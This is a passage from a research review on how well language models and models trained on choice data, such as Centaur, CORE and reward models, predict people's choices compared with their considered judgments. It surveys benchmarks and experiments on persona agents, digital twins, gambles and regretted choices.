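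However, the comparison sorts the questions by how much people agree, and both opinions and choices can be unanimous or divided, so the result doesn't show whether the training favours predicting opinions or predicting choices. The researchers also took the untuned models' predictions from the probabilities they assigned to each answer, but asked the tuned models to state percentages. This was reasonable because stated percentages worked much better for tuned models, but some of the measured effect of training could come from the change of method.

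All 45 models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are far more capable. Scores rose with model size and, among eight models, correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Today's models would therefore probably do better overall. It is harder to guess whether they would still do better on opinions than on choices, and the studies that include newer models use other tests.

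### Attitudes and behaviour on the same subject

SimBench mostly compares opinions on one subject with choices on another, so the subject could account for the difference. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, avoid this problem by testing only online security and privacy. They tested twelve models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, as *persona agents*, telling each to answer as a person of a certain age, sex, education and income, sometimes with a life story added. Four tests compare the agents' stated attitudes with published questionnaire results. Another eleven recreate experiments on behaviour, such as one in which people disclosed more about themselves on a casual-looking quiz than on a professional-looking survey.

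Averaged over all the models and types of persona, the agents scored 65.90 out of 100 for attitudes and 56.14 for behaviour. The two scores come from different formulas, so the gap by itself isn't a second case of opinions being easier to predict. The attitude score falls by 50 points for every standard deviation between the simulated average and the real one, so 65.90 corresponds to a typical error of about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

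The behaviour score uses the ratio r between how often the agents did something in one condition and how often they did it in the other. If r is 1, the experiment had no effect on the agents and they score 50. If r is greater than 1, the effect was in the right direction, and the score is:

score = 50 + 50 × (ln r / ln 100)

In an example that Li and colleagues give, 70% of agents disclose information on the casual quiz and 50% on the professional survey, so r is 1.4 and the score is about 54. The formula doesn't include the size of the effect in real people, so a simulation that exactly matched real disclosure rates of 70% and 50% would still score about 54. To score 100, the agents would have to do something a hundred times as often in one condition as in the other. An average of 56.14 could therefore describe a good simulation of modest effects or a poor simulation of large ones, and the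 ten-point difference from the attitude score is almost no evidence about which target is easier to predict.

Changes within each score are easier to interpret. When Li and colleagues wrote life stories tailored to the topic of each test, the behaviour score rose slightly, to 58.55, but the attitude score fell to 54.46, compared with 71.87 for life stories that described the person's general outlook on privacy. On a question about whether people shred or burn personal documents before throwing them away, 754 of 759 agents with the tailored stories gave the highest possible answer. With the general stories, 461 did, and many of the agents mentioned practical obstacles such as not owning a shredder.

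In another experiment, the researchers told the agents to weigh convenience, effort and risk as people do in everyday life. This improved the behaviour score by about three points on average and lowered the attitude score by about two. For example, one agent had rated its motivation to protect its accounts five out of five, but now answered three. Real people tend to give the more idealistic answer on questionnaires, so the new answer was a worse prediction of what they would say.

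The effects are small, but they matter for any test of the prediction gap. Whether a model better predicts what people do or how they describe themselves can depend on the instructions, so a gap measured with a single prompt may reflect the prompt as much as the model.

### Predicting particular people

Predicting what share of a group will give an answer is easier than predicting which members will give it. The pantry owner needs a model that is accurate about her in particular, so tests on individuals are closer to the original question.

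For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed more than 1,000 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model, which answered questions as the person interviewed. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the model matched people's answers 85% as well as people matched their own when they retook the survey. In economic games, where players divide money or decide whether to trust each other, the model's decisions correlated with people's at 0.66, after a similar adjustment for how consistent people were with themselves.

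The 85% for the survey and the 0.66 for the games aren't directly comparable, because the first measures how often answers matched and the second is a correlation. Both allow for the *noise ceiling*, the best accuracy possible given how often people repeat their own answers. The survey result may look better partly because the interviews helped the agents more with the survey than with the games. Someone who talks about politics in an interview has already answered some political questions, but she is less likely to have said how she would divide ten dollars with a stranger. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) point out in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* that outsiders can't tell how much the interviews overlapped with the survey, because the data are not public.

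Peng and colleagues ran a more demanding test of such *digital twins*, persona agents that each represent one real person. They started with a public dataset of Americans' answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, views, abilities and economic preferences. Earlier twins made from these data had matched people's answers 88% as well as people matched their own when asked again, but reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in the same people. The researchers invited the original participants back for 19 new studies and gave each person's twin the same questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether people would share an article or apply for a job.

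Accuracy here is one minus the distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. A twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a seven-point scale has an accuracy of 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers, 0.734 for a model with no information about the person, and 0.746 for a model given only the person's demographic details. The extra answers given to the twins, which had taken people almost two and a half hours to provide, hardly improved accuracy.

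The twins were somewhat better at ranking people. The correlation between twins' and people's answers averaged about 0.20, compared with 0.15 for the model that had only demographic details. Predictions can rank people better without being closer to their answers. For example, if two people would answer 2 and 4, predicting 3 and 3 is off by one point for each person, and so is predicting 3 and 5, but only the second pair puts them in the right order. Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none did better than GPT-4.1.

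These results do not clearly show the same advantage for opinions. The correlations were lower than average for political questions, even though SimBench's models did very well on surveys of American opinion. Both findings can be true because a model can correctly predict that 60% of Americans support a policy without being able to predict which Americans do. The correlations were also lower on questions where one answer was more socially acceptable, and the twins seemed to lean towards that answer. This tendency may do little harm to predictions about a group in which most people give the acceptable answer, but it makes the people who don't harder to identify.

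Peng and colleagues also found signs that models reproduce known results from their training data, a problem that affects tests of behaviour in particular. They tested the default effect, which is people's tendency to stick with whatever option has been preselected for them. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic version of the experiment but none in a new version, probably because the models' training data described the classic experiment. Li and colleagues took all their behaviour tests from published experiments, which they selected partly for being widely cited or replicated, so success on those tests might also be partly due to memorisation.

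### Moral judgments and the decisions that follow

A model might predict people's judgments well but predict them poorly when the judgments have consequences. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested this with stories about two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom has harmed her health, for example by drinking heavily. They ran 12 models, some both with and without extended reasoning, as simulated participants in an earlier study of human volunteers.

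The models rated the patient's responsibility for the behaviour almost exactly as people did, averaging 4.43 to people's 4.42 on a five-point scale where 5 meant definitely responsible. But most people gave the kidney to the patient with the healthier habits, while the models overwhelmingly preferred a random choice, with the explanation that deciding by past behaviour would be unfair. In most model families, reasoning brought the judgments of responsibility closer to people's, but not the allocations.

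As in SimBench, models predicted judgments well and decisions poorly. However, the decisions in this study were about giving kidneys to imaginary patients, which makes them further moral opinions with little bearing on whether models can predict conduct.

The researchers also did not ask the models to forecast what people would choose. A model playing a participant may give the view its training encouraged, even if it could have correctly predicted that most people would favour the patient with healthier habits. Asking each model what percentage of people would choose each option, as Hu and colleagues did in SimBench, would show whether it can predict people's choices even when it doesn't imitate them.

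The kidney case also shows how models could predict what people would endorse better than what they choose. If the participants had heard a good argument for choosing at random and many had changed their minds, the models' answer would have been a poor prediction of their first decision but a good prediction of their considered judgment. This is only a possibility, because the study has no data on what people thought after hearing such an argument.

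### Expecting people to be rational

If models' errors in predicting choices tend to go in one direction, that direction might show whether the models are describing what people would endorse instead of what they do. The clearest evidence comes from gambles. A simple standard of rational choice is to pick the gamble with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each prize times its probability. Someone who follows this rule will turn down a certain $4 for a 50% chance of $10, which is worth $5 on average, but many people would take the $4.

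Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, tested five models on almost 10,000 problems from the collection of gambles that SimBench also uses. When they told GPT-4o to reason step by step and predict what a person would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the expected-value rule but only about 0.61 with people's real choices. People followed the rule much less closely than GPT-4o predicted, with a correlation of 0.48.

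The tendency was generally stronger in more capable models. For Llama-3-8B, the smallest of the five, the correlation with the rule was 0.57. Without reasoning, the models were less rational but not much better at predicting people, and GPT-4-Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o in a side experiment to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions were less rational and closer to what the humans had chosen.

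People make a similar mistake about each other. In a second experiment, the models were given a person's choice among several sets of objects and inferred which objects she liked. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with those of human onlookers, because both were consistent with assuming that she had chosen rationally. A model can therefore closely match how onlookers interpret choices and still be mediocre at predicting them. The algorithm that Evans and colleagues tested on imaginary diners also matched onlookers' inferences reasonably well. In both cases, the onlookers may be wrong about the chooser.

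These models are from 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored better on gambles when it reasoned, which suggests that the problem may not affect later models in the same way. But it had not disappeared by 2025. Peng and colleagues' digital twins did unrealistically well on factual questions and did not show the compromise effect, in which people favour an option because it lies between two extremes.

### Simulated users and customers

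The gambles and most of the other choices described so far are artificial. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses records of what people did on Kuaishou, a Chinese video and shopping platform. Its benchmark, OmniBehavior, covers 200 users over three months and about 2.1 million interactions. A model receives a user's profile, history and current situation, and predicts, for example, whether she will like a video, how long she will watch it, whether she will buy a product or what she will write to customer service.

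Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest overall score of the 11 models, at 44.55. Three people who worked from the same information on a sample of the tasks averaged 56.11, so the model missed some clues that people could find. The histories were useful. On a measure where guessing gives 0.5, Qwen3-235B scored 0.67 with the user's own history and 0.49 with someone else's.

Real users liked, bought or otherwise responded positively to less than 10% of what they saw, and the models overestimated this engagement by 40–60%. Real users were often blunt or angry with customer service, while simulated ones were mostly polite and either neutral or cheerful. Chen and colleagues attribute the politeness to the training that makes models pleasant assistants. The simulated users were also too similar to one another.

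OmniBehavior tests choice prediction better than most benchmarks because it uses real choices, but it has no opinion questions to compare them with. Its top score of 44.55 is not directly comparable to SimBench's 40.80, because OmniBehavior combines several measures of accuracy, including another model's ratings of the simulated conversations, while SimBench measures improvement over predicting an even split among the answers.

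*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) found a similar error when a model simulated customers deciding whether to spend money. The study used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, most of them parents seeking a partner for an adult child. The customer paid in 793 conversations. Chen cut off a sample of these conversations at several points, gave a model the conversation so far and the customer's profile, and had it write the customer's next message. A second model then rated the real and simulated messages on a five-stage scale from resisting to deciding to buy.

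On average, the simulated messages overstated customers' interest by 0.09 of a stage for those who eventually paid and by 0.40 of a stage for those who did not. About 25% of the real messages from non-buyers showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. In one case, the real parent wrote "Busy", while the simulated parent asked about the price. Simulated non-buyers were much more likely than real ones to be considering paying (40% against 22%), but no more likely to be about to pay.

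Chen concludes that the model can't identify which customers are losing interest. However, part of the contrast between buyers and non-buyers would appear even with a perfect simulator, because a simulator is given the conversation so far but not its ending. Suppose two conversations are identical up to a point, after which one customer leaves and the other pays. Any reasonable prediction of the next message will tend to show too much interest for the first customer and too little for the second.

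This is roughly what happened when Chen told the model that the customer might be uninterested or impatient. The simulated messages then showed 0.10 of a stage too much interest for non-buyers and 0.19 too little for buyers. Some of the remaining difference may reflect information that nobody had yet, though Chen takes it as proof that better instructions can't solve the problem.

The average error is harder to explain away. Without the extra instruction, the simulated customers were too keen by an average of 0.24 of a stage. The error was largest after a sales pitch, when 75% of simulated customers seemed to be considering a purchase, compared with 45% of real ones. The finding comes from one company in one country. A model labelled the messages, but the result held when Chen used a model from a different developer.

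### Agreeable predictions and endorsed ones

In all these studies, the simulated people behave better than real people in some way. They calculate correctly, stay polite, protect their data and hear the salesman out. For some of these errors, it is plausible that the models are predicting what people would endorse rather than what they would do, which is the opposite of the hypothesis. For example, someone who throws away bank statements intact might well agree, on reflection, that she should shred them.

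Other errors don't look like predictions of what people would endorse. There is no reason to think that the parent who wrote "Busy" would, after careful thought, have wanted to discuss prices, or that someone who scrolled past a video would wish she had liked it. Even the gambles are unclear, because a person who took the certain $4 might decide on reflection that she had made a mistake, or she might say that certainty was worth a dollar to her. "Agreeable" describes the whole set of errors better than "endorsed" does, and an agreeable prediction will match a person's considered judgment in some cases and differ greatly from it in others.

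The good results on opinion surveys leave the same uncertainty. In a deliberative poll, a person answers once on the spot and again after studying the issue and discussing it with others. Two models could predict the first answer equally well, one based on the person's reasons and the other based on what people usually tell pollsters. They would get the same score on every opinion survey in SimBench, but only the model that used the person's reasons would have much chance of predicting the answer after deliberation.

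## Models trained on records of human choices

The models in these benchmarks learned about people mainly from general text. Researchers have also trained models directly on records of what people chose. If any models predict what people will choose better than what they would endorse, these models should, because they are trained only to make accurate predictions.

### Centaur

The best-known example is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. In many of the experiments, people choose repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts. Others test memory, planning or how people learn categories. The researchers rewrote each session as a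 text containing the instructions, what the participant saw and chose, and what happened next.

*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on a narrower set of data. Binz and colleagues left Llama's original parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original total. During training, they scored only Centaur's predictions of participants' responses, not its predictions of the instructions.

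Centaur's researchers tested it on the 10% of participants they had held back from training. They scored it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each choice a person actually made, averaged over choices, so lower is better. A score of 0.44 means that the model typically gave the actual choice a probability of e^−0.44, or 64%.

| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Specialised psychological model |
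|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| A familiar planning task, retold with magic carpets | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| Three slot machines, a number absent from the training data | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logical reasoning, a subject absent from the training data | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | None available |

Centaur also beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments. Psychologists normally fit such models to each person separately, but Binz and colleagues fitted one version to everybody. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that this put the specialised models at a disadvantage. The comparison with Llama doesn't have this problem, and it shows that training on choices makes a model better at predicting choices, including some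 in experiments that were not in its training data.

The records contain only the button each person pressed, not the one they would have pressed after a night's sleep or an hour's discussion, so the model can't distinguish a careless choice from a careful one.

### Does Centaur use the task or only the habit?

Several critics have argued that Centaur uses the wrong method to predict people's choices. Xie and Zhu (2025) found in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that Centaur could beat the specialised models even with no description of the task. They attribute much of its advantage to patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one.

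Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed or replaced parts of the text in four of the tasks that Centaur predicted best. When they deleted the instructions, Centaur still outperformed the specialised models on all four tasks. When they deleted everything except the choices, it outperformed them on two. When they replaced the instructions with one to always output the letter J, Centaur still predicted the participants' actual choices. It did best with the original text in every case, so it was using some of what they removed.

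Liu and Ding conclude from the J test that Centaur doesn't understand instructions. That may be true, but the test is a poor measure of how well Centaur predicts people. If a transcript shows someone who was told to press J and has pressed other keys forty times, a sensible forecaster will expect her to keep ignoring the instruction. *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) aptly describes Centaur as predicting how a story about a participant continues from its beginning, rather than taking part in the experiment.

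The strongest evidence against the shortcut explanation comes from Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They fine-tuned fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and removed information from the transcripts in stages. In one experiment, for instance, people learn which shapes belong to which category. The researchers could delete the instructions, or replace "a small white triangle" with "a shape" while keeping the layout of the text. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

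share retained = (guessing score − score with text removed) / (guessing score − score with full text)

A model scores 1 if it loses nothing and 0 if it predicts only as well as guessing. Across eight of the models and 27 experiments, the average score was 0.84 without instructions, −0.12 when the details of what people saw and were told were also missing, and −0.26 with only the past choices. Xie and Zhu's result therefore seems to hold for some tasks but not for most.

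The test may exaggerate how much the models normally rely on the missing details. A model that merely lacked information could guess and score 0, so scores below 0 suggest that the altered text also misled the models. Oh and Gobet also tested their own models rather than Centaur itself.

This dispute matters for the prediction gap because a model that relied on the pantry owner's past snacking could predict tonight's snack without any information about whether she approves of it. If the model used the details of each situation instead, it would have at least some of the information she would consider if she thought it over.

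### Simulating more than one choice

Centaur normally predicts one choice at a time, given the person's real earlier choices. Namazova and colleagues show why this can make a model look better than it is. Suppose one of two slot machines pays out more often for fifty rounds, and then the other does. Someone plays the first machine until the change and the second one from shortly afterwards. A rule that repeats the person's previous choice predicts every choice correctly except the first and the switch. But if the rule has to generate the whole sequence from its own earlier choices, it never switches machines.

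When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play this game, feeding its own choices back to it, it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs it kept choosing the same machine to the end. Llama adapted more realistically, although it was worse at predicting the single choices of simulated players. Centaur also failed to reproduce people's tendency to explore more when they have more rounds left. In contrast, Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur earned about as much as people did on the same task and explored to a similar degree. The two teams summarised the behaviour differently, which may explain part of the disagreement.

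Other failures appear outside the training data. The cognitive scientist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, according to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a *Science* news story reposted by Kritik Bakis. People usually recall about seven, so Centaur's result is a very poor prediction of human memory.

Weakness over many steps would be a particular problem for a model that simulates a person's reflection to predict what they would endorse. To predict what the pantry owner would conclude after a week of reading and argument, the model would have to simulate the week, and each error would affect what came after it. It could instead predict her conclusion directly, but it would need examples of such conclusions to learn from.

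### What Centaur's developers found next

According to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Centaur's developers did not respond to questions about Liu and Ding's findings. Their later papers are relevant to the criticisms. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) introduced Psych-201, a larger collection with about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. Centaur predicted people better than the original Llama did on tasks that were not in its training data, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, so it had not merely memorised the old experiments.

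Oh and Gobet's results suggest that the improvement is less dependable in smaller models. All fourteen of their fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning on familiar experiments, but only three did so on eighteen unfamiliar ones. Most of the fourteen were smaller than that model, so size explains some of this result.

*A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, 2026) then introduced CORE, a far simpler model that predicted choices better than Centaur with 452,608 parameters to Centaur's 70 billion. CORE reads a transcript as a sequence of speech sounds and stores associations in a layered memory, where it records mainly what it failed to predict and old associations fade. On held-out sessions from 62 studies, it typically gave the real choice a probability of about 64%, against 52% for Centaur, and it did better in 47 of the studies. The comparison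 favours CORE because its training included other sessions from all 62 studies, whereas Centaur had learned only from Psych-101.

CORE is the clearest case so far of a model predicting choices accurately without any knowledge of what people would endorse. It was not trained on novels or advice columns, and it can only output button presses. When Binz and Schulz ran it as a simulated participant, it reproduced all 11 of the effects they tested on exploration but only 7 of 12 on language and social judgment. For example, it failed to reproduce how wording changes people's answers to moral dilemmas. Its success shows that a model can predict many laboratory choices very well without knowledge of what people would endorse, though it doesn't show that larger models lack that knowledge.

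### Beliefs and actions after training on small samples

Centaur was trained on millions of choices. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity*, tested how well fine-tuning works with only a pilot study's worth of data. The data came from a game in which 929 Americans played robbers deciding which of two beaches to raid for treasure. A queen announced that she had installed new security, which may or may not have been true. Each player estimated how likely it was that the security was at one beach, the other or both, and then chose a beach or called off the raid.

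Without fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played the robber very differently from people. When its simulated players named one beach as the most likely to be protected, they nearly always raided that beach, whereas people did so 24.7% of the time. The simulated players never called off a raid, and the 929 of them gave only 19 different combinations of beliefs, compared with 340 among the humans.

Fine-tuning on about 30 people from one of the experiment's eight versions raised the number of combinations to between 244 and 374, depending on how the researchers picked the sample. It also cut the mismatch between beliefs and actions by more than half. Fine-tuning on a quarter of the players from all eight versions brought the mismatch rate to 23.8% or 24.4%, almost exactly the human figure. The simulated data were still unreliable for research, because the best model reproduced ten of the 13 statistically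 significant relationships in the human data and added three false ones.

These models became more human partly by learning to raid a well-guarded beach about a quarter of the time. Some players who did this may have had a reason, and others might have seen it as a mistake if someone had pointed it out. The experimenters did not ask them, so a model trained on their choices learns the mismatch between beliefs and actions in either case. The fit between people's beliefs and actions therefore doesn't show what they would endorse, and a model can match that fit perfectly while copying decisions they would take back.

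Other projects use a wider range of data. Oh and Gobet list Socrates, which was trained on large social-science surveys; Be.FM, which draws on the behavioural-science literature; and HumanLLM, which uses social media. Surveys and social media posts mostly add stated preferences rather than considered judgments.

### Reward models as predictors of choice

Far more people use assistants shaped by reward models than will ever use Centaur. A reward model also learns from choices, in this case a rater's choice between two replies. It gives each reply a score, r, and developers usually convert the scores into a prediction with a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

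probability that the rater picks A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If reply A scores 2.1 and reply B scores 1.0, the difference is 1.1 and the predicted probability that a rater picks A is 75%. Equal scores give 50%. The prediction depends only on the difference, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual picks as probable as possible.

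Suppose that 100 people each tell an assistant that they plan to leave their jobs and open a café. Reply A congratulates them on their courage. Reply B asks how many months of rent they could pay without customers. When they see both replies, 75 people pick A, and a reward model trained on their choices learns to score A about 1.1 points higher than B. A year later, someone asks the same people which reply they would rather have received, and 60 now pick B. A reward model trained on these later answers would score A about 0.4 points lower than B.

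The same formula can represent either considered judgments or first reactions, depending on when somebody asked the rater and what she knew at the time. Gebreegziabher and colleagues observed that developers usually collect ratings before anyone can know how the advice turned out. The rater also hasn't heard a good argument for the other reply, or received the same kind of flattery from the assistant every day for a month. Often she didn't ask the question herself, so she will never learn the outcome.

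Some ratings are more careful. Developers write guidelines for raters and sometimes pay experts to check the replies. A doctor who spends twenty minutes on two answers about a drug gives something close to a considered judgment of their accuracy, but that rating doesn't record whether the patient found the answer helpful.

The formula also doesn't account for how strongly people feel. If 75 raters barely prefer A and 25 think it is terrible advice, the scores are the same as if all 100 felt equally strongly. Reflection could matter most in such cases, because the majority doesn't care much about its choice.

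### Why more training could widen the gap

Records of choices are easy to collect because people produce them while doing something else. A video platform can collect millions in an afternoon. A considered judgment takes hours of someone's time, and often requires an organiser, balanced information and other people to argue with. Developers who want more data will therefore mostly get more records of choices. It is reasonable to infer that training could make a model better at predicting choices than considered judgments, even if it initially predicted both equally well.

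In a made-up example, a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions, ten of which are conflict items. It gives the same answer whether it is asked what someone will do or what she would endorse. For simplicity, people's choices and judgments are equally consistent in this example.

| | Before training on choices | After training on choices |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 90 ordinary items | 63 | 81 |
| Conflict items where it predicts the choice | 5 | 9 |
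| Conflict items where it predicts endorsement | 5 | 1 |
| Total correct on choices | 68 | 90 |
| Total correct on endorsement | 68 | 82 |

The model has improved at both tasks, but its scores on them, which were equal before, now differ by eight points. The higher totals also obscure a decline on the conflict items, where a good prediction of endorsement would be most useful. The model now answers one of these correctly, down from five.

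The example assumes that the model gives one answer to both questions, but a language model can answer them differently. It might learn more about what people do while keeping what it learned about regret from advice columns. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur performed about as well as Llama on standard tests of other abilities, which suggests that this kind of training need not erase much, but Oh and Gobet found some loss in abilities far from the training data. Neither result shows whether the model keeps its knowledge of what people would endorse.

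The scarcity of considered judgments may also matter less than one would expect from the raw numbers. Oh and Gobet trained models on one-sixteenth of Psych-101, then repeatedly doubled the amount. Their largest model improved by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008 with successive doublings, so the last few million choices added little. Wang and colleagues substantially changed a model's behaviour with data from about 30 people. If models learn as easily from considered judgments as from first responses, a few thousand good judgments might do more to narrow the gap between predicting choices and predicting endorsements than millions of extra choices would do to widen it. These experiments don't test this, because they all trained models on first responses.

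None of the studies measured endorsement before and after training, so the inference remains untested. In the Psych-201 paper, Binz and colleagues measured only the change in prediction. They compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, which usually includes learning from ratings, and found that this training made the models worse at predicting people's responses. The loss was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the loss grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even though the models without this training kept improving.

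The assistant learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly, which doesn't require knowing how people play slot machines. So fine-tuning on choices seems to make a model better at predicting them, while training on ratings seems to make it worse. For an assistant, the gap between accuracy on choices and accuracy on endorsement would widen only if accuracy on endorsement fell even further. Psych-201 can't be used to check this because it contains no considered judgments.

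## Experiments on eliciting preferences from choices, statements and regrets

Records of people's choices don't show which choices they would stand by. Several recent experiments test what a model or a researcher can learn when people explain what they want, correct themselves or regret something, but most of these experiments still count a prediction as correct only if it matches what the person chose.

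### Past choices compared with written instructions

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked whether an AI agent serves someone better when given her past choices or her instructions. Instructions can leave out something important. In their example, a traveller asks an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover, which she would have ruled out if she had thought of it.

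In the experiment, 267 Americans chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. The lotteries offered different sums of money with different probabilities. With those choices still in view, participants wrote instructions for an agent that would make similar choices for them. They then made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would compare these with the agents' predictions. For each participant, one copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 received the first 13 choices and another received the instructions. Either agent's decisions could determine the participant's bonus, so participants had a financial reason to write good instructions.

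| What the predictor knew about the person | New choices it matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two easy past choices | 68% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| Her 13 past choices | 74% |
| Her 13 past choices, using an economic model instead of Claude | 75% |

Two past choices were enough to match the instructions when they came from the harder questions, but not when they came from the easy ones, because nearly everyone answers those the same way. The economic model describes a person's attitude to risk with a single number, which sets how quickly extra money loses value for her. For instance, if value rises with the square root of the sum, a certain $4 is worth 2 and a 50% chance of $10 is worth 0.5 × √10, or about 1.6, so she takes the $4. Claude did no better than this model, which suggests that 13 choices contain little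 information beyond what the model already captures.

The advantage of choices over instructions is statistically reliable but small, at less than half a question per person. The two agents disagreed on 25% of the predictions, and because each question had two options, exactly one agent was right in each disagreement. A three-point advantage overall therefore means that, of every 25 disagreements, the agent with the choices was right in about 14 and the agent with the instructions in about 11.

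Ellis and Huang attribute the difference to people's difficulty in putting their preferences into words. Participants wrote 239 characters on average, while Claude's versions averaged 1,546 and performed about as well as the choices. A written description can therefore hold the useful information in 13 choices. But Claude worked out that information from the choices, so the result doesn't show that participants knew it and failed to write it down.

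The agent with the instructions did worst for people whose choices violated the standard theory of rational choice. Suppose someone prefers a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefers a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair divides every probability in the first by four, so the theory requires the same preference in both. Participants could show up to four such reversals. Each reversal lowered the match rate by 4.1 percentage points for the agent with the instructions and by 2.6 for the agent with the choices. Among people with no reversals, the two agents did about equally well.

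Ellis and Huang suggest that people who show more reversals have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. These people may instead have described the rule they wanted to follow and then not followed it. If so, their instructions might be a good guide to what they would endorse, and an agent that obeyed them would score lower for doing so. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it scored both agents on the participants' choices. It compares two kinds of input for predicting choices and provides no direct evidence about endorsement. Ellis and Huang also say that when temptation or a wish to look good makes people's statements differ from their choices, it may be unclear which of them an agent should match.

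Participants also had to pick one of the two agents to act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the one that went on to match more of their choices, which is not significantly better than chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so wrong picks came mainly from wrong expectations. This result slightly understates participants' judgment, though, because there were only 13 new choices and the agents' scores often differed by a question or so. Luck would have determined whether many of the picks were right, even for someone who understood both agents perfectly.

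### Choices that people take back

An earlier experiment, also with lotteries, shows how researchers can observe endorsement more directly. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates, whether they accepted six rules of rational choice. One was transitivity: if you prefer A to B and B to C, you should prefer A to C. Another was independence, the rule that the $30 and $40 choices above break. Accepting a rule meant letting it choose for them, possibly for real money. About 85% of participants accepted each rule, while only about 11% accepted deliberately absurd opposites, such as preferring C to A in the transitivity example.

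The participants then chose between lotteries that Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected to tempt them into breaking the rules. Those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Finally, the researchers showed each participant every case in which her choices conflicted with a rule she had accepted. She could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing.

Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of these 468 conflicts, dropped the rule in 13% and left the conflict in place in 37%. So an accurate prediction of the original choice would often have been wrong about the revised one. A model that assumed people would always side with the rule would also have been wrong about half the time. For independence, people changed their choices in only 34% of conflicts and left 47% unresolved.

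Some of the unresolved conflicts probably reflect tiredness, since people left more of them towards the end, especially in a version of the experiment that gave them more to review. Some of the corrections may also mean little. When Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated the independence test online with 500 people, participants who had accepted the rule changed their choices to fit it in 31% of conflicts. Participants who had accepted its absurd opposite changed their choices to fit that rule at the same rate. If people will correct their choices to follow even an absurd rule, a correction is weak evidence of what they endorse.

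In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time. People revised their choices to fit a sensible rule significantly more often than to fit its absurd opposite for only two of the six rules: transitivity, and the rule that removing an option you didn't choose shouldn't change which of the others you prefer. Few people accepted and then broke some of the absurd rules (one had only seven such conflicts), so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. A new online experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the rule about removing options, with smaller effects than in the laboratory.

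Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the absurd rules had made the sensible ones look more attractive than they are. They left the absurd rules out, let people revisit all their choices, and used lotteries that give people a reason to break a rule. This is one of their pairs:

| Chance | Lottery A pays | Lottery B pays |
|---|---|---|
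| 18% | €0 | €9 |
| 20% | €30 | €9 |
| 42% | €9 | €0 |
| 20% | €0 | €30 |

Lotteries A and B both offer a 20% chance of €30, but A also offers a 42% chance of €9, compared with 38% for B, so A is the better choice under the usual rule. But someone who chooses A has a 20% chance of getting nothing and seeing that B would have paid €30. In an earlier experiment with smaller prizes, 42% of people chose B.

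Herweg and colleagues counted a violation of a rule as a mistake if the person ended up following and supporting the rule, and as intentional if she kept breaking it and ended up rejecting it. About 70% of the violations that clearly fitted either description were intentional. They also cite experiments in which many people kept their earlier choices after researchers confronted them with an argument against those choices.

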